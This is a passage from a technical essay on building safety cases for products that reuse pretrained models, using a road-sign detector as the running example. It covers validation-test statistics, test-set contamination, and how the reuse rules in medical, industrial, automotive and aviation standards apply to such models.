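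Fine-tuning can also reduce this robustness. *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared retraining a whole network with retraining only its last layer. Across ten datasets, retraining the whole network gave on average 2% higher accuracy on images like the fine-tuning data but 7% lower accuracy on images from different conditions.

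Retraining every layer makes F4 more believable, because no part of the network is exactly as the supplier left it, but it may also damage the robustness that made the pretrained model attractive. Kumar and colleagues found that retraining the last layer first and then the whole network avoided most of this loss of robustness, so an integrator may be able to strengthen F4 and still keep most of the robustness. The integrator would still have to test the retrained model in the conditions that matter.

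### The best case for the method

An integrator that gave up pretrained weights would often end up with a worse product. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) showed that pretraining helps models cope with wrong labels, uneven classes and inputs designed to fool them, and helps them recognise unfamiliar inputs. Accuracy on inputs designed to fool the model was about ten percentage points higher than the previous best. A road-sign team with too few pictures of heavy rain has good reason to want these benefits. Requiring it to train from scratch could make the car more dangerous, even if the safety case became tidier.

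This is a strong argument for using pretrained weights, but it does not support F4. If pretraining makes the detector better in heavy rain, the pretraining data affect what it does in those conditions. An integrator that claims this benefit in its safety case cannot consistently deny the data's influence elsewhere in the same case.

A better defence starts from the fact that AMLAS requires only that the data make an adequate model possible. If the integrator's own dataset is good enough to train an adequate detector from scratch, it meets this standard without any help from the supplier, and the pretrained weights are an optional improvement. The integrator can demonstrate this by training a detector from scratch and testing it, then comparing this detector with the fine-tuned one in each condition to check that the pretrained weights have not made anything worse. A strict assessor could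 still object that Hawkins and colleagues want *all* the development data to satisfy the data requirements, and that the pretraining data are part of them. But the integrator would have some evidence to put under F4.

The definition of F4 also suggests a direct test, in which the integrator fine-tunes several unrelated pretrained models on the same road-sign images and compares the resulting detectors. Paterson and colleagues point out that training involves chance, so even models trained on the same data differ. The integrator should therefore train several detectors from each pretrained model and look for differences between suppliers that are larger than those between repeated runs.

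If the detectors agree in clear weather but disagree about half-hidden signs in fog, the pretraining data still affect their output in fog, and the integrator knows to collect more images of such signs in those conditions. Agreement is weaker evidence that the pretraining data no longer matter, because the suppliers may have trained on many of the same pictures from the web, which would lead their detectors to make the same mistakes.

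Adding similar images to the fine-tuning data, the obvious remedy for a failure found this way, may not be enough. Hawkins and colleagues explain that a developer can usually find a model that gets one particular example right, but that this model may not be robust to the whole class of failures the example belongs to. The integrator should check the repair on new examples that the developers have not seen.

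How far F4 is credible depends mainly on how the integrator adapts the model:

| How the integrator adapts the model | Example | Support for F4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trains from scratch | SMIRK | Not needed |
| Retrains all layers for a narrow task, with many labelled examples | A road-sign detector | Best, and the integrator can test it |
| Retrains only the last layer | A classifier on top of a fixed image model | Weak, because the supplier's data shaped every feature it uses |
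| Trains a small adapter for open-ended text | A coding assistant | Weak if even rare failures matter |
| Writes instructions only | A language model behind an interface | None |

The road-sign detector has a narrow task, with 43 classes, a list of conditions and a correct answer for every image, so the integrator can see which cases have too few examples. A coding assistant can produce far too many different programs for anyone to list them all and check whether the fine-tuning data cover them. Fine-tuning can still make the assistant much safer, but the integrator will struggle to tell how much of its behaviour the new data determine.

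An integrator that only gives the model instructions doesn't change its weights and has no fine-tuning data to argue from. Performance then depends heavily on what data the supplier happened to collect. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues examined 34 models that handle images and text. Without fine-tuning, a model's performance on a concept rose roughly in line with the logarithm of how often the concept appeared in the pretraining data. If one improvement took ten times as many examples, the next improvement of the same size took about ten times as many again. An integrator that relied on such a model to recognise a rare road sign would want to know how many pictures of that sign the supplier had, and could not find this out from its own data.

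## Arguing from validation tests

An integrator can test a finished model whether or not the integrator fine-tuned it. Tests measure the combined effect of everything that went into the model, so the integrator does not have to separate the supplier's contribution from its own. The argument is that if the finished road-sign detector passes enough independent tests on British roads, it no longer matters whose images trained it.

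How well this works depends mainly on how rare failures have to be, and on whether the model had already seen the test data.

### Verification in AMLAS

AMLAS deals with this kind of evidence in Stage 5. Testers have to carry out at least one verification activity for every ML safety requirement. If they rely on tests, the argument for one requirement looks like this:

- G5.1: The model satisfies the ML safety requirement.
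  - G5.2: Verification of the model is independent of its development.
  - G5.3: The model satisfies the requirement on the test data.
    - G5.5: The test results show this.
    - G5.6: The test platform is similar enough to the platform in the product.
    - G5.9: The test data are sufficient to verify the intent of the requirement in the operating context.

Hawkins and colleagues want verification to be more independent of development when the model is more critical. The verification data might come from different hospitals than the development data, and the testers might belong to a different team or organisation. Developers who can see the verification data tend to work around particular examples instead of improving the model in general. The testers therefore keep a log of how they prevented this.

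The data should also be challenging. Paterson and colleagues recommend collecting them with an "adversarial mindset". The data must be accurate and relevant, but need not be balanced or complete. For the road-sign detector, the testers add images at the extremes of each condition and images of combinations known to trouble human drivers or earlier autonomous systems, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. If they cannot photograph a combination, they alter existing images to produce it.

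G5.9 is harder to support. Hawkins and colleagues expect the results to show coverage of the relevant conditions and their combinations, but under AMLAS the team decides how many tests to run.

Testers can also use *formal verification*, for example to prove mathematically that small changes to an input will not change the model's answer. This requires the weights, so an integrator with access only through an interface cannot do it. Paterson and colleagues add that the methods do not yet scale to many of the networks in industrial use. The results can also be hard to interpret. As Hawkins and colleagues point out, testers learn little about how a network copes with rain from a proof that it tolerates pixel changes below 0.06 on one image.

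An integrator can do most of Stage 5 without the supplier's help, because it knows where the car will drive and can choose hard cases and hire outside testers. G5.2 is the exception, because the supplier is one of the model's developers and the integrator does not know what data the supplier used.

### How many tests a failure rate needs

Suppose the detector misses a proportion *p* of stop signs in certain conditions, and each test presents one randomly chosen sign in those conditions. The detector passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and it passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, testers choose *n* so that this probability is at most 5%:

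$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For a failure rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the testers need 59 tests without a failure. For 1%, they need 299. When *p* is small, the required number of tests is close to 3/*p*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
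| 1 in a million | About 3 million |

The 95% describes the test procedure. It means the tests would probably have caught a detector this bad, not that this detector has a 95% probability of being good.

The formula also shows which failure rates a test with no failures can rule out. Reichherzer and colleagues mention an evaluation in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini model never misgraded its work in 2,800 runs. That result rules out a failure rate above about 1 in 930 with 95% confidence, but a model with a true rate of 1 in 5,000 would also show no failures more often than not.

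The road-sign team has a more demanding task, because the detector has to work across the whole grid of road conditions. Ruling out a 5% miss rate in each of the 1,728 combinations takes

$$1{,}728 \times 59 = 101{,}952$$

tests for stop signs alone, about twice the number of images in Hawkins's whole dataset.

Even this is optimistic, because it holds only if the detector never fails a test. A detector that misses only 1% of signs, a fifth of the permitted rate, has a 55% chance of passing all 59 tests, so it would fail in more than 700 of the 1,728 combinations. A sensible test plan allows for some failures, but this requires more tests. Allowing one failure raises the number per combination to 93, and allowing two raises it to 124.

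A combination where the detector does poorly can also pass by luck. If the detector missed 5% of signs in 100 of the combinations, about five of those would pass. To be 95% sure that no such combination passed, the testers would need 204 tests without a miss in every combination in the grid, or 352,512 in total.

These calculations suit requirements that a model either meets or fails in each test, such as finding a sign. Testing against a threshold for mean average precision requires other statistics, because that metric is calculated over a whole set of images.

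### Frames, signs and drives

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, and video makes it easy to violate this assumption. A car at 50 km/h covers the last 80 metres to a stop sign in 5.8 seconds. In that time, a camera running at ten frames a second takes 58 pictures. A tester who counted each frame as a test would have almost enough tests for the 5% claim from a single sign.

All 58 pictures show the same sign in the same light, with the same dirt on it, so each further success adds little information. Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem, interviewing several members of the same household. For *m* frames whose results have a correlation of ρ with one another, the effective number of tests is roughly

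$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the 58 frames are worth about two independent tests.

The simplest solution is to count each approach to a sign as one test, which the detector fails if it misses the sign in more than 5% of the frames. The testers then need 59 approaches, to different signs and on different days. The result limits the share of approaches that the detector fails, which arguably matters more for safety than the share of frames in which it misses the sign.

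Photographs can have the same problem. Hawkins's dataset matches the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public collection, in size and in its 43 classes, and Paterson and colleagues also took their images in Germany. The benchmark's photographs come in series of 30, each showing one physical sign, so 52,000 images would show only about 1,700 signs. A team that splits such images into development and test data should therefore keep each series together.

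### Representative tests and hard tests

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) adds that tests can predict reliability in use only if the test cases are statistically representative of the inputs in use. This condition conflicts with the advice in AMLAS to look for hard cases.

Suppose the detector misses 10% of signs in fog and 1% otherwise, and there is fog on 2% of drives. The overall miss rate on the road would be 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 1% = 1.18%. On a verification set with fog in half of the images, it would be 5.5%. Each figure is correct for its own mix of conditions, but using the second to predict performance on the road would be far too pessimistic. The opposite mistake, using a test set with no fog to predict performance on foggy roads, is more dangerous.

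A team can use hard cases to look for weaknesses and a separate random sample of ordinary driving to estimate the overall rate. It can also test each condition separately and weight the results by how often the condition occurs:

$$p_{\text{road}} = \sum_c w_c\, p_c$$

Here *w*_c is the share of driving in condition *c* and *p*_c is the failure rate in that condition. The weights come from traffic and weather records, so an integrator can work them out as well as anyone else.

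### Repairs after a failed test

A team that finds a failure will normally want to fix it, perhaps with further fine-tuning. The fix produces a different model from the one that passed the earlier tests, so the team should restart its count of successes from zero.

Littlewood and Strigini are similarly cautious about ordinary software. They think we can gain confidence in a repair only by running the program for a long time without the repair causing a failure. They also show that testing and repair bring diminishing returns. In data from one command and control system, after 40 failures the total time on test was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures early, so the remaining faults take longer to find and removing each one improves the program less.

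### Failure rates that testing cannot establish

A 1% failure rate for a road-sign detector may be acceptable if other parts of the car compensate for it. Functions that people's lives depend on directly can have much stricter targets. Littlewood and Strigini cite the requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. They do not think this is excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

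Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate how much testing it would take to demonstrate a similar target. They consider a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side. One failure is also too few to estimate the failure rate with any precision.

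Testing can be practical for systems that make few decisions. Butler and Finelli's figure of 1.14 million years is for software that handles ten inputs a second. If it handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the same target would need about 16 months of testing. But Butler and Finelli point out that slower systems usually need more time for each input, and that someone also has to decide whether each answer is correct, so a ship's voyage planner that produced one plan a day might still take too long to test.

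Judging the answers can be the most expensive part of testing an AI system. Adelard notes that in most applications a person must either define the right answer for each test in advance or review the model's output. At two minutes per answer, 3,000 reviews would take 100 hours, which many companies could manage. Three million would take 100,000 hours, or more than 50 years of full-time work for one person.

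According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general functional-safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing for safety-critical software but recognises that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) attribute no modern aircraft accidents to failures in verifying that the software met its safety requirements. Aviation's usual verification methods are code review, static analysis and testing, which depend on a strong understanding of how the software works. Engineers seldom understand learned behaviour this well. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that black-box methods such as random testing deliver "very low confidence" in machine-learning components, and that critical systems need different methods, not just more effort.

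### The value of prior confidence

Knowledge of how a model was made can reduce the number of tests it needs. Bayesian inference quantifies this reduction. An assessor starts with a *prior*, a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini show that an assessor with no prior knowledge of a system's reliability, after seeing it run for *t* hours without a failure, should give it a 50:50 chance of running another *t* hours without one. Such an assessor would therefore need 10⁹ failure-free hours to establish a median time to failure of 10⁹ hours.

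An assessor can rarely justify a complete prior. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, updates every prior that fits them and reports the least favourable result (*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, 2025).

Suppose the integrator wants to claim that its detector fails on fewer than 1% of approaches to a stop sign. The developers aimed for 0.1%. Based on how they built the detector, an assessor believes with probability θ that they met this target, and has no other beliefs about the failure rate.

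The worst prior puts the probability θ at exactly 0.1%, the highest rate that counts as success. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above 1%, where the detector violates the claim but has the best chance of passing the tests anyway. After *n* tests without a failure, the probability that the claim is true is at least

$$\frac{\theta\,(0.999)^n}{\theta\,(0.999)^n + (1-\theta)\,(0.99)^n}$$

Setting this to 95% gives the number of tests:

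| Prior confidence that the detector meets the 0.1% goal | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 83 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 10% | 569 |
| None | No number is enough |

If the assessor's confidence falls from 90% to 50% because the argument about the data is missing, the integrator needs 243 more tests, or almost four times as many in total. At a target of 1 in 10,000, with a development goal ten times stricter, as before, the number of tests rises from 8,302 to 32,715. The last row of the table shows that the method can't produce confidence from tests alone, so the assessor must have some other reason to think that the detector might be good.

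The weak point is the origin of the 90%. AMLAS does not turn a data argument into a probability. One option is to use the developers' record. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has produced *k* successful products out of *k*. An assessor who knew nothing else would put the chance of another success at

$$\frac{k+1}{k+2}$$

Eight successes give 90%, and no record gives 50%. They consider this formula's assumptions optimistic, because it treats every project as an independent trial with the same chance of success.

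The formula also counts only products that resemble the new one. A company that had built eight good detectors from images it chose itself could use its data argument to show that the ninth was similar. If it built the ninth from an unfamiliar supplier's model, the earlier eight would provide much less evidence about it. Even 50% might then be too high, because a lack of evidence is not a reason to consider success as likely as failure.

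The extra tests also only partly replace an argument about the data. If the testers never photographed signs in wet snow, another 243 tests of the same kind would not reveal that gap, but a good data argument might have.

Conservative methods can also allow for tests that are not fully independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that, for failure-free tests, allowing for dependence makes little difference to the conservative result under certain prior beliefs but can make a large difference under others. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes cases in which the assessor's confidence eventually falls as successes accumulate, because a system that is not quite good enough could also produce a very long run of successes if each test nearly repeated the one before.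 A similar concern applies when a tester keeps adding frames from the same drive.

### Test data the model may already have seen

The integrator can record how it kept the verification data away from its own developers, but it cannot do the same for the supplier. If the supplier collected its training data from the web, that data may include published test examples. Such *test-set contamination* undermines G5.2.

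Contamination makes tests less informative. Suppose 30% of the images in a 299-image test were in the pretraining data, and the model gets all of those right from memory. Only 209 images then measure its performance on new signs, and a perfect score rules out a failure rate of 1.4% instead of 1%. An integrator that knew the 30% figure could correct for it by adding tests, but it cannot reliably find that figure without the training data. If all of the images were in the pretraining data, a perfect score would be no evidence of how the model handles new signs.

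There is good evidence that test material contaminates the training data of language models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020), the paper on GPT-3, describes an attempt to remove test material from the training data. A software bug left some of it in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. For a quarter of the tests, the researchers flagged more than half of the examples as possibly contaminated, although removing those examples usually changed the scores very little.

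*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) shows a larger effect for some models. The researchers wrote more than 1,000 new problems to match a popular public test. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, while the strongest showed little sign of having memorised the public test.

For images, the results are more reassuring. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues compared CLIP's training data with 35 test datasets. The median overlap was 2.2%, and they found none for the German road-sign benchmark. They could check because they worked at OpenAI and had the training data. An integrator using a different model could not assume the same result.

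Several methods try to detect contamination from outside:

- **Estimating whether the model saw a given text.** These methods look for text to which the model assigns unusually high probabilities. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) found that they barely beat random guessing in most settings.
- **Testing the order of the examples.** A public test usually has a fixed order. A model that never saw the file should not find that order more probable than a shuffled one. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black-Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a statistical test with a known rate of false alarms. It can prove that a model saw a test, but a negative result doesn't prove the opposite.
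- **Searching the training data for matching text.** This requires the data, and it can miss reworded examples. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-weight model on paraphrased test questions. Its scores rivalled those of GPT-4, a far stronger model, and simple text matching did not catch the paraphrases.

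The first two methods need the model's probabilities, which some interfaces don't provide. None of the methods can certify that a test set is clean, so an integrator that needs clean data should collect its own.

### Fresh, private test data

The integrator fixes the version of the pretrained model, then films signs from its own cars and keeps the recordings private. The supplier cannot have trained that version on these recordings, because they did not yet exist.

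The supplier may still have trained the model on older pictures of the same junctions, but a random sample of future driving gives a fair estimate of performance on those roads, however much the model has memorised. If the supplier's data include half of Britain's stop signs, about half of the stop signs that customers meet will be ones the model was trained on, and the sample will have the same mixture. The estimate will become too favourable if the company later sells the car in a country whose signs the supplier never collected.

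The integrator also has to keep the test data from influencing the model. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, every test sends an image there, and the supplier might train the next version on it. A contract can forbid this, but it is safest to use new images for each version. The integrator's own developers can also bias the results by adjusting the model after each round of tests until it does well on those particular images.

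A lower score on fresh data does not prove contamination. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes a new ImageNet test set built by following the original method as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14%, but Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images, not to repeated use of the old test set. The explanation may not matter much for a safety case, which should use the lower figure if the fresh images represent the road better.

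The main disadvantage is the time required. A car that recorded 50 suitable approaches a day would need more than five years to complete the 101,952 tests for stop signs, even if the weather were always right for the next test. A realistic plan would use a fresh random sample for the overall failure rate, fresh recordings for the most dangerous combinations, and altered images for the rest. The altered images would provide weaker evidence, especially if the originals were public.

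### Whether testing can be enough

Adelard considers testing alone very unlikely to give the necessary confidence in an AI component. Testers of ordinary software often check boundary values and assume that the program behaves predictably between them. A learned model can fail far from any obvious boundary, so correct answers to two similar images do not guarantee a correct answer to one in between. Adelard adds that if a team splits one dataset into training and test sets, both can have the same systematic gaps.

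Random sampling addresses the point about boundaries, because the formula for *n* requires only that the tests be independent and representative, not that the model behave smoothly. If a model fails on 1% of inputs, scattered unpredictably, 299 random tests have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure. Using fresh data from the road also avoids the problem of splitting one dataset. But sampling does not show where the remaining failures are, and the result applies only while conditions stay the same.

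Adelard's doubt is therefore strongest for very low failure rates. Writing for a nuclear regulator, it says that testing cannot feasibly demonstrate the reliability typically required of safety systems. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concludes that the reliability levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

Some products need only modest reliability. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 hours, a rate they say field tests can demonstrate. With 95% confidence, this would take about 3,000 hours of representative driving without a failure, or 300 hours for each of ten cars. This failure rate is acceptable because the driver can correct a gentle drift, while a separate limiter prevents violent steering.

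## Rules for reusing software and models built by others

Long before machine learning, safety engineers used components whose development they had not seen. An infusion pump may run on a commercial operating system whose developers never considered infusion pumps, and the pump's manufacturer may never see the operating system's design documents. Safety standards permit this under certain conditions. If a pretrained model could meet the same conditions, the integrator would have a recognised reason to trust it without knowing the pretraining data.

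The conditions for reuse differ between industries, but most rely on some of the following: a specification to compare the component with, a limited set of functions, a version that doesn't change, and a history of use in similar circumstances.

### Medical devices: software of unknown provenance

IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, calls such a component *software of unknown provenance* (SOUP). The term covers generally available software that nobody wrote for the device, as well as older software without adequate development records. If a software failure could injure someone, the manufacturer has to:

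- specify what the component must do and how well;
- specify the hardware and software that the component needs;
- record its name, its maker and the exact version;
- check the maker's published list of known faults for any that could lead to a hazard;
- plan how to handle updates, fixes and the end of support.

A manufacturer can do most of this for a pretrained model without the supplier's help. It writes the functional requirements itself, and it can keep using the same version if it has the weights.

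The list of known faults is harder to compile for a model than for a database. The maker of a database can report that version 4.2 loses the last record if the power fails during a save, and the manufacturer can work out whether that matters. A model's errors rarely have such a clear trigger. Its supplier might report that it does badly in fog, but nobody can list all the scenes on which it fails. Even the functional requirements are harder to write, because current AI applications generally lack a specification of expected behaviour, as Adelard observes.

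A manufacturer could therefore comply with the SOUP rules and still know very little about its model. *Evaluating Pre-trained 3rd Party AI Models in Medical Device Software Development* (St John Lynch, McHugh and colleagues, 2025) calls pretrained models "a special kind of SOUP" and argues that the existing rules do not adequately cover their risks. As evidence of confusion in the industry, it reports a quiz of 44 people at a conference on medical device cybersecurity. Asked what a pretrained model was, 34% chose "SOUP item" and 43% chose "AI component". A pretrained model can be both, so the quiz probably overstates the confusion, and the paper describes it as only an early indicator.

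Their main contribution is a checklist for manufacturers, which they compared with a 2024 Chinese standard on pretrained models in medical devices, YY/T 1833.5. On the pretraining data, it asks about:

- the types of data, such as speech, photographs or medical images, and the equipment that recorded any medical data;
- the amount of each type, and how the supplier divided it for training and testing;
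- the source, quantity and quality of the labels;
- how the supplier selected and cleaned the data;
- the task the supplier originally trained the model for.

These questions overlap considerably with the AMLAS properties. For example, the question about equipment concerns relevance, and the one about label quality concerns accuracy. The checklist also mentions completeness, but a supplier that does not know the device's purpose cannot judge whether its data are complete enough.

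Many of the questions are about how much documentation the supplier provides, and the supplier may provide none. In that case, St John Lynch and colleagues recommend a "worst-case" approach to verification and validation, but they do not define the worst case. For a model that reads chest X-rays, it might mean testing every type of scanner and every group of patients as if the pretraining data had included none of them. This approach relies on the argument from validation tests, so it has the same limits on how rare a failure it can rule out.

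Good answers about the training data may not be enough either. St John Lynch and colleagues describe a group that wanted to find adverse drug reactions in Swedish patient records and started from SweDeClin-BERT, a language model adapted to Swedish clinical text. The model's training data seemed highly relevant, but the group still had to label more examples and fine-tune the model further before it reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of around 0.8.

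The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) goes further than IEC 62304. In its guidance on off-the-shelf software, the FDA asks makers of higher-risk devices for assurance that the software's developer used suitable methods, and recommends an audit of that developer. If an audit is impossible, the software may not be appropriate for the device. A large AI company seems unlikely to let every device manufacturer audit its training.

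The FDA has also begun to address pretrained models directly. In a briefing paper for a November 2024 advisory meeting on devices that use generative AI, it recognised that a manufacturer building on another company's *foundation model* (a large pretrained model that others adapt) may lack information about how that company trained it. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers that used a pretrained model to state which dataset the supplier pretrained it on. This is easy for a network pretrained on ImageNet, but most large language models have no named pretraining dataset.

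The Consumer Technology Association, a US trade body, has asked the FDA to clarify the duties of companies that supply foundation models. According to St John Lynch and colleagues, the association argues that these companies should not be subject to the FDA's quality system rules. If the FDA agreed, device manufacturers would be responsible for evidence that only their suppliers have.

### IEC 61508: three routes for existing software

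IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, offers three ways to use existing software in a safety function:

- **Route 1S:** show that the original developers followed IEC 61508.
- **Route 2S:** show that the software is *proven in use*.
- **Route 3S:** assess software whose developers followed some other process.

Each route also requires a safety manual that describes the software precisely enough for someone to assess the safety function that depends on it.

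Route 1S is unlikely to help, since suppliers of general-purpose models do not normally train them under IEC 61508.

Route 2S looks more promising because popular models are used so much. For a function that operates continuously, the lowest safety integrity level in IEC 61508 allows up to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour. By the 3/*p* rule for tests without a failure, about 300,000 failure-free hours would support that rate with 95% confidence, and 10,000 copies in constant use would accumulate that much use in 30 hours. The highest level allows up to 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour and would require about 300 million failure-free hours.

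But these hours count only if the software has a clearly restricted function, the version is the same and the earlier conditions of use were close to the new ones. Someone must also have noticed and recorded the failures. Millions of people asking a language model to improve their emails would provide almost no evidence about whether it can read gale warnings for a ship's voyage planner. Even for a similar task, users may not notice a wrong answer, and if they do, they may ask again rather than report it.

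Route 3S requires a specification of what the software must do in its new application, and documented testing and review of all parts of its design and code. An integrator with downloadable weights could read every line of the program that runs the model but would learn little about the model's behavior, which depends almost entirely on the weights. Engineers cannot review billions of weights the way they review code. The closest equivalent would be to review the data that determined the weights, so for a learned model Route 3S still depends on the data argument.

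ISO and IEC have recognised that the older rules do not fit all AI. Their 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TR 5469, classifies AI technology partly by how far existing standards can be used to show that it is safe enough. ISO says Class I covers technology for which following ISO 26262 is sufficient. A large pretrained model is very unlikely to belong there. The three parts of the follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, cover requirements, guidance and examples. All three were still drafts in 2025, so an integrator could not yet use them as an established alternative to the IEC 61508 routes.

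### Cars: qualification and proven in use

ISO 26262 lets a carmaker *qualify* an existing software component that its developers did not build to the standard. The carmaker needs a specification of the component, including its interfaces, known faults and behaviour in abnormal conditions, and must then show that the component meets it in normal operation and when something fails. The qualification holds only while the component stays unchanged.

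The carmaker could use the ML safety requirements as the specification for a fixed road-sign detector and test against them. But one of the usual checks on the tests would be of little use. At the highest safety level, the carmaker measures how much of the component's code the tests execute, because code that never ran might contain an undiscovered fault. A typical image network does almost the same calculations for every image, so a single photograph of a stop sign could execute nearly all of the code.

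ISO 26262 also has a proven-in-use argument, with its own targets. It divides safety requirements into four levels, from ASIL A (the least strict) to ASIL D. The carmaker needs only 70% confidence in the incident rate λ, so the number of hours without an incident is

$$T = \frac{-\ln 0.3}{\lambda} \approx \frac{1.2}{\lambda}$$

For ASIL A, the rate must be below 10⁻⁷ an hour. Showing this takes 12 million hours of driving, or a year's driving by 30,000 cars at 400 hours each. For ASIL D, the rate must be below 10⁻⁹ an hour, which takes 1.2 billion hours, or a year's driving by three million cars.

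A large carmaker could reach these figures and then reuse a detector from one car model in the next, provided that the weights, camera and roads were practically the same. It would not need to know who had collected the training images, because the detector would already have operated in enough of the conditions that mattered.

However, developers can never use this argument for a product's first release, and retraining the model resets the count of operating hours. Even if the truck in the AMLAS road-sign example had driven for years without an incident, its record would not transfer to the car, because the car's team fine-tunes the weights and uses them in a different vehicle. A carmaker that always switched to the newest pretrained model would never build up enough hours.

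### Safety elements out of context

A company can also develop a part under ISO 26262 before it knows which car the part will go into. ISO 26262 calls such a part a *safety element out of context*. The developer assumes a set of safety requirements and conditions of use, builds the part to meet them and documents the assumptions. The carmaker then has to check that the assumptions hold for its car.

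McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult in practice, because the developer has to analyse every possible use. One of them advised on a flat motor for electric cars. A car might have one motor for each wheel, one for each front wheel and one on the rear axle, one for each rear wheel only, or just one on the rear axle. The same fault can have different effects in each arrangement. If a motor that drives one wheel suddenly brakes, it may pull the car to one side, whereas a motor on the axle would slow both rear wheels. McDermid and colleagues say that analysing all these arrangements is more complex than analysing an actual design.

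There are only about four arrangements to consider for the motor, but a general vision model could end up in a car, a wheelchair, a warehouse robot or an X-ray machine. Each has its own hazards, and the model's supplier could not analyse them all. The supplier could state assumptions broad enough to cover every use, but these would be of little use to a carmaker. Or it could exclude safety-related uses altogether. Microsoft does something like this with its healthcare models, which it says are for research and model development and were not designed for clinical use as they are.

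The approach suits a narrower model better. A supplier could develop a stop-sign detector for an assumed car on UK roads, with a particular camera at a particular height. It could derive data requirements from those assumptions, collect images to match and give the carmaker the finished data argument. The carmaker's own camera might be half a metre higher, in which case it would work out whether the difference mattered. It would still have to decide whether to believe the supplier's claims, but it would not have to analyse the images from the beginning.

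Because ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 26262, these options remain available when a component contains a model. But no clause or annex title in ISO/PAS 8800 mentions bought-in or pretrained models. The closest is Clause 15, on confidence in AI development frameworks and software tools. It is relevant to the program a supplier uses to train a model, but even a reliable program can train a model on unsuitable data. An integrator therefore has no obvious substitute for the dataset obligations elsewhere in ISO/PAS 8800.

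### Aviation: EASA's objectives for reused models

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, has written more specific guidance. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from 2024, has a section on reusing models, including open-source and commercial off-the-shelf ones. It gives three objectives for the *applicant*, the company that seeks approval:

- RU-01: "perform an impact assessment of the reuse of a trained ML model" before building it into the product.
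- RU-02: "perform a functional analysis" of an off-the-shelf model to confirm that it suits the requirements and architecture.
- RU-03: analyse the model's unused functions and "prepare the deactivation of these unused functions".

The impact assessment in RU-01 compares the model's intended behaviour, performance and operational design domain with those of the new application, and also covers the available documentation. EASA explains that models are generally trained for specific tasks on data aligned with a given operational design domain. That describes a runway detector from another aircraft, but a general-purpose model has no original domain for the applicant to compare with the new one.

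RU-03 has a similar problem. An applicant that uses a 43-class sign detector only for stop signs can ignore the other 42 outputs. A language model that reads weather warnings can also write poems and computer programs, and the applicant cannot simply switch these abilities off because they are not in separate parts of the model. The applicant can restrict the model's inputs and outputs, but this does not remove the unused abilities.

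Two kinds of reuse are especially relevant to an integrator, and EASA treats them differently:

| Part of the process | Off-the-shelf model used as supplied | Model that the applicant fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|
| Functional analysis and unused functions (RU-02, RU-03) | Apply | Apply to the original model |
| Data management | Only for a test dataset | For the datasets used in the new learning process, with one possible exemption |
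| Seven objectives on learning (LM-03 to LM-08 and LM-11) | Supplier's documentation can count, otherwise they apply | Apply |
| Configuration management (CM-01) | Applies, with attention to the model's version and documents | Applies, with attention to the original model's version and documents |

Under the entry on data management for off-the-shelf models, the applicant collects and checks a test dataset, but the data management objectives do not extend to the data that trained the model. An integrator could do all of this itself. No other entry in these documents comes as close to dropping the safety argument about training data.

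This relief is limited. EASA says that the seven objectives on learning become applicable if the supplier's documentation is not good enough for them. An applicant that cannot see how the supplier trained the model would have great difficulty meeting these objectives. The configuration objective also applies to off-the-shelf models, and the anticipated way to comply includes keeping the training data under configuration control, which an applicant cannot do with data it has never had.

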